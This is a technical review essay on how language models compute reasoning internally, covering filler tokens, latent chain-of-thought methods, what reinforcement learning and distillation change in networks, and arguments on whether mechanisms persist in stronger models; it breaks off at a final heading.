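Written reasoning gives a model more tokens to compute with and a place to record results. Filler tokens help separate these two effects. One of Greenblatt's tests put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and the model then had to answer immediately. The filler is fixed in advance, so the model can't write a result into it, and a value computed in layer 20 still can't reach layer 19 of a later token. Filler therefore allows more parallel computation, but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

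With filler, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, so the gain isn't smaller simply because of a lack of tokens. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers, and repeating the problem five times gave 51.2%. A commenter suggested that the prompt might just make the model try harder. Greenblatt then tested a prompt that said filler would follow but didn't include any, and accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with an ordinary prompt.

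GPT-4 and GPT-4o did no better with filler or repetition, and Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain. The effect was larger on the fact questions, where filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions and Opus 4's from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions. Newer models can therefore use extra tokens for internal computation, which older models couldn't. This is another gain that moving computation into text doesn't explain, though nobody has traced what the models compute at those tokens.

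### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from something that filler lacks, but the model may not use every step it writes. A direct test is to edit one step and let the model continue. Suppose the edit changes 254 to 264 in the written steps for 127 × 82. If the model then answers 10,424, it was using the written number. If it still answers 10,414, it either noticed the error or calculated the answer internally, and it may not have needed all the written steps.

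Studies of model internals suggest that models compute both in text and internally. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) cites work that found attention heads carrying results from earlier written steps into later ones, as must happen if computation has moved into the text. It also cites work that found models keeping track of intermediate values internally while they write. Qwen3-32B reached many correct sums despite faulty written steps, which also suggests that a model doesn't always rely on its text.

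A model could move only part of its computation into text, reading one partial result from the text and recomputing another internally. Editing the written steps one at a time would show which results the model reads, provided the researcher also checks whether it comments on the change or corrects it.

### Models that never practiced answering directly

Testing a model without written steps may understate what it could do internally. A model trained to write out its reasoning may have had little practice at answering immediately, and may never have developed internal mechanisms that its layers have room for. Scores also depend on the prompt. On questions that required adding two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when Greenblatt gave no examples and stated the question once, but 84.7% when he repeated the question five times. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so he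 used a workaround and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. This could have lowered its scores, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised them.

A fairer comparison trains a separate copy of the same network for each way of answering. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) reprints such results from the team that developed Coconut. Coconut lets a network take extra steps without writing anything, by feeding its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In training, these hidden steps replace written ones in stages. The tests were GSM8K, which has school mathematics questions, and ProsQA, which has puzzles about following links between invented categories.

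| What the network learned to do | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Write its steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Take hidden steps, taught in stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Take hidden steps, taught without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, the copy of the model trained to answer immediately still did far worse than the copy that wrote out its steps, so lack of practice at this can't explain the whole gap. On ProsQA, writing out the steps made almost no difference, so the benefit depends on the task.

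The network in the last row had as many hidden steps as the one above it but did slightly worse on GSM8K than the network that answered at once. Extra steps did not help until training taught the network how to use them. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may likewise come from worked examples that teach the model a procedure, rather than from the longer computation.

Removing a network's hidden steps can understate what it could learn to do without them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with Coconut, and it scored 35.7% on GSM8K. When they removed the hidden steps at test time, it scored 7.7%. That is less than half the score of the network trained to answer at once, which comes from a different study, though the two studies' Coconut scores are close. If reasoning models behave the same way, Opus 4.5's 45.2% underestimates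 what it could learn to do in one pass, and the difference between 45.2% and 90.6% overstates how much of the work requires text.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model that reasons in hidden steps carries more information from one pass to the next, because it passes forward a whole vector instead of one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyzes how this affects the number of steps a model needs. The paper represents a calculation as a network of small operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. A model that reasons in text can finish in a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations. A model that reasons in hidden vectors needs only as many steps as the longest chain of operations, because one vector can hold several results.

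Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so a model that writes out each result needs seven steps. A model with hidden steps can finish in three by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair. For 127 × 82, it could compute 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254 in the same step. The proof assumes that the vectors can grow with the size of the calculation and that each input length can have its own network, so a real model of fixed size may fall well short of this.

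Reasoning in text also has an advantage over hidden steps, because a model can choose its tokens at random. Xu and Sato prove that this lets it estimate quantities that would be impractical to compute exactly, such as the number of solutions to some problems. They define hidden steps as deterministic, so a model can't use this method there.

Zou and colleagues suggest another advantage. Choosing a token rounds off small errors. If a model's internal representation of 254 is slightly off but it still writes "254", the next step starts from the exact number. A hidden vector passes the error on. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error after $M$ hidden steps is

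$$\mathbb{E}\lVert E_M\rVert^2 = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $\sigma^2$ is the noise added to each of its numbers at every step, and $L$ is the factor by which a step stretches existing errors. If $L$ is 1.1, the error after ten steps is about 27 times the error after one. If $L$ is 0.9, it is only 4.6 times as large and never exceeds 5.3 times. How much damage the errors do therefore depends on the network. Zou and colleagues also assume that the noise is never large enough to change a written token, which rules out the written errors that real models make.

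The theory fits the scores in the table, where hidden steps did worse than text on arithmetic but better on ProsQA. Zou and colleagues argue that hidden steps do better on ProsQA because a hidden vector can represent several possible paths at once, while a written token commits the model to one.

### Whether hidden steps contain real steps

Earlier researchers had read out which categories a Coconut network favored after each hidden step. Several candidates had appreciable probability at first, and then the probability moved toward those on the right path. The researchers took this as a search that explores many branches at once. Aswal and colleagues tested this interpretation on ProsQA by comparing Coconut with a network that used learned filler tokens in place of hidden steps, so nothing passed from the end of one step to the start of the next. The filler-token network showed the same pattern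 and scored 95.4%, close to Coconut's 98.0%.

Coconut still scored 97.8% without its hidden steps. Activation patching also suggested that the answer did not depend on these steps, since restoring their values after corrupting the question did not recover the right answer on ProsQA. Coconut seems to work out its answers to these puzzles while reading the question. The pattern that looked like a search reflected information that could be read from the hidden steps but that the model did not need for its answer.

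On arithmetic, by contrast, removing the hidden steps cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, and that of CODI, another hidden-step method, from 41.8% to 25.6%. Restoring all the hidden steps together also repaired corrupted runs better than restoring the question did. The hidden steps therefore affect the answer, but these tests don't show what each one computes. The learned-filler network reached 26.4% accuracy, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from extra room to compute and part from feeding results back.

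Liang and Pan looked for the individual steps with a task whose intermediate results are known. The network starts with one number and, for each further number $x_t$, computes

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

A three-layer transformer was trained with CODI, in which one mode of the network writes its steps and another learns to reach a similar internal state just before the answer. In this experiment, the second mode used six hidden steps. Given the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the transformer has to compute 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which is 14 modulo 50, and then 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which is 7 modulo 50.

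The intermediate result, 14 in this example, was readable throughout the six steps. Patching showed that the network used it. When Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, restoring the first hidden step recovered about 80% of the lost answers. Restoring the marker just before the hidden steps, after the second layer, recovered all of them. So the network had apparently computed the intermediate result before it fed any vector back, and the early hidden steps mainly passed that result on to the answer. Restoring the later hidden steps had no effect, even though the result was still readable there. The last input reached the answer without passing through the hidden steps.

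With three multiplications, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier inputs the network can discard. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the later steps don't depend on which one it was. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different numbers different, so every earlier input continues to matter. Accuracy fell in this case, and the intermediate results became faint or disappeared. CODI has six hidden steps regardless of the task's length, while a model that reasons in text can write another line for each multiplication.

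## What reasoning training changes inside the network

An ordinary language model can write out reasoning steps when prompted, so written steps alone don't distinguish a reasoning model. Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing model further, which changes its weights. This training could build new mechanisms or teach the model to use its existing ones better.

The starting point is often a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

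$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

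The main alternative is distillation, which trains a student model to predict, token by token, solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. Those solutions may contain steps that the student would never have tried.

### What base models can solve in many attempts

If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, trained models should solve problems that their base models can't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

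$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones and even loses some. In contrast, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

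A high pass@k at large $k$ is weak evidence of a usable ability, because someone still has to pick the right answer out of hundreds. Some right answers may also be lucky guesses. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to problems that the base model rarely got right. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Luck also can't explain the programming results, since each program has to pass a set of tests.

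But even valid solutions don't show that training left the mechanism unchanged. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will succeed in 8% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 128. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed in 61% of attempts. Pass@k only measures whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts, so pass@128 is close to 100% in both cases, even if training rebuilt whatever carries out the steps.

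### Steering a base model toward reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains of reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in a model's internal values, to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that is added to the base model's internal values to push it toward that kind of step.

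The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever the two preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal state to choose which steering vector to add. These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap closed |
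|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 8% for the four distilled models. (The researchers report 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average if QwQ-32B is counted as one of them.) They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The three largest models are the fairest comparison because they share a base model and end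 with similar scores.

The choice of steering vector mattered. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed only 20% to 28% of the gap when the kind of step was picked at random, down from about 77%. Steering the base models in random directions made them perform worse than no steering.

However, the steered model gets help from the reasoning model, whose preferences determine where the steering happens. Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on school mathematics questions, while the 7-billion-parameter one scored 71.5%. Something other than mathematical ability, such as a failure to stop and state its answer, probably lowered the larger model's score.

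Steering shows that a capacity was available in the base model, but not that the trained model uses it in the same way. Researchers could test this by finding which parts of the base model a steering vector works through, then disabling the same parts in the reasoning model. If accuracy hardly changed, the reasoning model would probably be using a different mechanism.

A much smaller intervention can also work. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as the version trained by reinforcement learning if researchers choose just the first two tokens of its answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives "Alright" as an example of an opening that works for Qwen3. Base models seem to learn from their training text that careful reasoning follows certain openings, and an arbitrary token can take on the same role if it replaces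 the usual cue in that text. Because no reasoning model guides the later steps, this is better evidence than steering that a base model can reason by itself once it starts. If reinforcement learning mainly makes such openings more common, it is reweighting what the base model can already do.

### A backtracking signal in the base model

Distillation may build new mechanisms partly from representations the base model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they subtracted the overall average internal vector from the average shortly before a backtrack.

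The two models gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding either direction to the base model did not. The base model therefore represents something that triggers backtracking in the distilled model, but does not backtrack in response to it. Ward and colleagues infer that training connected existing information to a new behavior, which would extend the base model's mechanisms.

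The direction only partly explains backtracking. It was active on many tokens where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracking happened without it. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though less than adding the direction did. The result comes from one distilled model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way.

### Circuits and features before and after training

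Researchers had asked similar questions about ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that it often put a thin "wrapper" over a model's earlier abilities, which came back after light pruning or a little retraining. Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama model and its fine-tuned versions used the same circuit to track which object was in which box, and that fine-tuning made the circuit work better. Researchers who later compared reasoning models mostly found that old parts survive, but some also found new ones.

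Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, extracted circuits from models before and after reasoning training. After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the attention heads and all of the MLPs from the base model's circuit, and gained many new heads. The researchers conclude that the new heads "extend, rather than replace" the existing mechanisms. GRPO added far fewer heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated.

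Turning off the heads gave mixed results. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, turning off several of the new heads lowered accuracy on a set of competition problems from 66.2% to 59.0%. Turning off heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it to 53.0%, so the heads that seemed to have dropped out were still contributing. This is further evidence against replacement, but it also shows that the circuits missed important parts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, turning off the new heads raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four questions.

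The circuits may also reflect how a model starts an answer as much as how it reasons, because Park and colleagues found them by contrasting the two models' openings, such as "To determine the" and "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the turnover in circuits under GRPO could also be noise, since repeated extractions from the same unchanged network can give quite different circuits.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on a base model and all its later checkpoints together. Each feature then stands for the same direction throughout training, so they did not have to match separate circuits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short run of reinforcement learning with GRPO substantially changed only about ten features, mostly near the output. The features that grew were ones that mark arithmetic signs, the edges of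 formulas and breaks between steps.

Adding these features to the starting model raised the share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of right answers regardless of format changed much less, so adding the features mainly reproduced the improvement in formatting. But 2,000 further steps of training raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, which can't be explained by formatting.

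Du and colleagues also found a set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially lowered accuracy. Adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. A mechanism can therefore matter even if adding a fixed vector can't activate it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the same limitation could explain why steering recovered so little for the distilled models they tested.

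Probes can also miss a new mechanism. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe. The untrained models chose a best move at most 8% of the time, even with the required answer format imposed on them, while the trained models did so 27% to 76% of the time. Yet in the best model, probes of a middle layer could read whose turn it was, the stage of the game and the strategic situation about equally well before and after training. The arrangement of the vectors did change, and the stage of the game became much more prominent in it.

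Nagar and Tan conclude that training reorganized existing information without adding any. This conclusion covers the concepts they tested, but not how the model chooses a move. They took the probe readings before the model began to write its reasoning. When they later copied internal values at the answer position from one board to another, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases at layer 25 of 28. Copying the values at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The improvement in the model's play may therefore not come from the reorganized middle layer.

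### Reinforcement learning that reaches new solutions

The models that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had mostly trained on standard school and competition problems. Researchers who use problems the starting model nearly always fails have reached different conclusions.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by colored markings. They wrote a new programming language for it, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

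Training with a plain pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected from the GRPO formula. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for every test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped, and the trained model eventually solved the whole set. The researchers call this grokking, but they measured only behavior, so the only resemblance they showed to the small networks is in the shape of the curve.

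In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show what a new solution can consist of. They trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. For example, if "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a", the network can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for reducing long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit.

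Before this training, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". By about iteration 12,500, these combined steps outnumbered single ones. This is relocation in reverse, since the network no longer writes down a result that it used to. The original network might have solved more of the problems with a larger token limit, so training added a shorter procedure.

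The failed attempts helped the network find valid combinations. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions to a problem are right, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the right solutions and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. GRPO makes that step more or less common roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 right solutions and 9 of 12 wrong ones, the difference is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the shortcut becomes rarer. Training only on the right solutions would teach the model to copy it. In the experiment, this kind of training improved results faster at first but leveled off and produced many more invalid steps.

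In the small network, a combined step could be a memorized string, so Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, with new variable names each time. On four sets of 40 problems that were too long for single steps, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a combined step that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

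Reinforcement learning probably extended what the small network had already learned, building new steps from pieces acquired in pretraining. When the pretraining text rarely showed several shortening steps in a row, combined steps did not reliably develop, and adding more isolated shortening steps to the text didn't help.

Other training runs produce no new methods, even when one would help. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve modular arithmetic problems by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. Working forward suits problems that ask for a result, and working backward suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models taught both methods got at least 95% right, mainly by learning which to use. Models taught only one leveled off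 at about 60% (forward) or 50% (backward) and never developed the other.

The difference may depend on how far the new method is from the old one. A combined step merges steps the network already takes, while working backward requires a different order and inverse operations. The training also differed, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped after 500 to 1,000 steps. Results on other tasks fit the first explanation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, could handle more numbers and new forms of expression. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy mostly stayed near zero on mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

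To test whether combined steps extend the old mechanism, researchers could find and disable the neurons in the trained Qwen3-4B that carry out single simplification steps. If the combined steps also failed, they would depend on the old mechanism. If they still worked, reinforcement learning would have built a separate one.

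## Arguments from present mechanisms to stronger models

Every mechanism described so far comes from an existing model, usually a small one. A forecast about a stronger model needs a further premise, either that mechanisms tend to persist as models improve or that they tend to change. Researchers have offered general arguments for both.

### The record of past surprises

Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will be Qualitatively Different*, argues for change from the history of machine learning:

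1. Increases in scale have repeatedly produced qualitative changes, meaning new kinds of behavior and not just better scores.
2. These changes are becoming more frequent.
3. So we should expect stronger systems to behave in ways that earlier trends don't predict.

Steinhardt gives four main examples, which he dates to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data, so IBM published a statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949. Faster computers then made deep networks practical. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. The last example is grokking.

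Steinhardt's four events are too few to establish a rate. He concedes in a footnote that selection and recency probably bias his list, but he offers to bet that more such changes will happen.

Of Steinhardt's examples, only grokking involves a network that comes to do a familiar task by a new mechanism, and those networks had a single task. When translation moved from hand-designed systems to neural networks, engineers replaced one program with another. GPT-3's new ability may have had no effect on how it did older tasks. The argument is therefore better evidence that stronger models will gain new abilities than that they will do old tasks in new ways. A sudden gain also doesn't show what changed inside a network, because, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out, it could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones.

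### Crisp concepts and alien ones

Evan Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, expects a model's concepts to change with its ability. In Olah's view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. Concepts become crisper as models approach human ability. Beyond that point, Olah expects them to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. If mechanisms work on concepts, the mechanisms should change too.

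Olah called the summary "pretty accurate", but it offers little evidence. To support the claim that stronger models learn crisper concepts, Hubinger cites one comparison, in which the weaker AlexNet is harder to interpret than the image classifier InceptionV1. The claim that concepts then become alien is a conjecture. Daniel Filan, in a review posted under Hubinger's essay, doubts even the comparison. He argues that researchers can't be confident that a network's concept matches a human one unless they know how the network constructs it. He adds that a wide enough search for the image that most activates a neuron often turns up something unrecognizable.

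A model can also become easier or harder to understand without changing its mechanism. A confused concept might become clearer while the steps that use it stay the same, much as Llama3-70B seems to have a better-developed set of the heuristics found in smaller models. Even a simple model can use a mechanism unfamiliar to people, such as a one-layer network that adds by combining angles on five circles.

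### Many ways to do the same task

Philosophy supplies a more general argument. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular brain state, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the point to whole sciences. Money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a ledger, so a law of economics needn't correspond to any single law of physics. Applied to neural networks, the argument from multiple realizability goes like this:

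1. Many mechanisms can produce the right answers on a task.
2. Training rewards right answers, whatever mechanism produces them.
3. So a stronger model's success on a familiar task is no reason to think that it uses the familiar mechanism.

This removes one reason to expect continuity, but it doesn't make change likely. That depends on how often training arrives at each mechanism. If it arrives at mechanism $i$ with probability $p_i$, two separately trained models use the same one with probability

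$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If training is equally likely to produce any of ten mechanisms, two independently trained models will have the same one 10% of the time. If training produces one mechanism 90% of the time and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally, the two models will match 81% of the time. The number of possible mechanisms matters little if training can reach only a few of them.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives two reasons to think that training leads to few distinct solutions. First, a harder goal has fewer solutions, so fewer are available to a network that must do many tasks at once. Second, networks favor simple solutions, and the paper suggests that larger networks do so more strongly.

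These reasons apply to a network as a whole, and may allow many ways of doing one easy task, such as adding two small numbers. They also don't suggest that stronger models keep the mechanisms of weaker ones. If fewer solutions meet harder goals, training a model to do more may rule out a mechanism that was good enough for a weaker model. Huh and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a model with a million parameters and one with a billion would represent a dog quite differently.

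### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known argument for continuity. It proposes that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If this is right, a stronger model that learns from similar data should contain an analogue of a circuit that researchers found in a weaker one.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked in GPT-2 Medium for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found all of its parts and the same general plan, but one part had a different and more useful role in the larger model. In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads lower the logits of all the names, perhaps to hedge the prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, a head of this kind attends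 only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers only that name's logit. By their measure, it was the most important head in the circuit.

Merullo and colleagues then compared this circuit with the one GPT-2 Medium uses to name the color of an object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 appeared in both circuits. The model got only 49.6% of the color questions right. Three heads that suppress wrong names in the first task were also active in the second, but their signal was noisy. When the researchers made those heads and the name-lowering head behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. So a model can have a mechanism that contributes little to a task where it would help, and a stronger model might improve just by using it.

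Newer work on images also supports universality. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* describes a method for finding features that two large vision models share. A few hundred shared features typically gave 89% to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both models. But agreement between two large models doesn't show that either resembles a small one.

Critics object to the word "analogous" in the universality hypothesis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks a testable definition, and proposes one. Two networks may encode the same features along different directions, which match only after a single rotation is applied to all of one network's vectors. On this definition, probes and steering vectors should transfer between networks after the rotation better than ablations of particular parts do. A looser definition would make universality easier to confirm but less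 useful for prediction, as with the template that covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make a bolder claim about representations, the vectors that networks compute from their inputs. They propose that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on one statistical model of the world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall.

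To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the $k$ pictures with the most similar vectors in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many neighbors the two lists shared. If the lists for pair $i$ have $m_i$ neighbors in common, the score over $n$ pairs is

$$S = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{nk}$$

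Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs, two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that size alone can inflate such scores (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Longer vectors look more alike by chance on many measures, and deeper models offer more layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured how much agreement remained. On a measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correction lowered the correlation between agreement and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude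 that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on a common overall arrangement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the second half of that conclusion. They linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, and compared which pairs the two models linked. Agreement on these links also rose with ability, although they span the whole arrangement. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$ match in the two models, after rescaling:

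$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when $\tau$ is 1 and almost none when $\tau$ is 0.01. Agreement rose less with ability at smaller, stricter values of $\tau$. This evidence suggests that models converge much more on which things are related than on how far apart they are.

Other papers question what these measures show. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its defenders specify which kind of sameness they mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be accidental correlation, which larger models produce more of.

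Even if models' representations fully converged, their mechanisms could still differ. Clock and Pizza, for example, both start from numbers on circles but combine them differently. Also, if strong models resemble one another and weak ones differ, as Huh and colleagues found among 78 vision models, a weak model that improves must change its representations before it can settle into the shared form. The hypothesis would therefore support continuity only between models that are already close to that form, and a score of 0.16 gives little reason to think that they are.

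### Skills added one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a picture in which progress is mostly extension. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network learns the most frequently useful ones first, and a larger network gets further down the list. If the $k$-th unit is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then after $n$ units the loss is above its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to

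$$n^{-\alpha}$$

This would explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia. If the number of units grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model ten times as large has about 17% less avoidable loss.

They built an artificial task in which this happens. It had 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

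In language models, the evidence is less direct. Loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to several units that each help a little. The improvement could also come from one mechanism that gradually gets better, or from a series of mechanisms that replace one another. The loss curve can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that did an old task equally well in a new way would have the same loss. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger network keeps the smaller one's units, and that scaling might completely change what networks learn.

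The simplest version also doesn't account for abilities that appear and then fade, such as in-context learning in some small transformers. Michaud and colleagues suggest that letting some units depend on others may be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the basic idea but revises how long each skill takes to learn, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the units to derive a scaling law for models that see the same text repeatedly. Accurate predictions of loss wouldn't confirm that old mechanisms persist.

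### The extrapolator's circle

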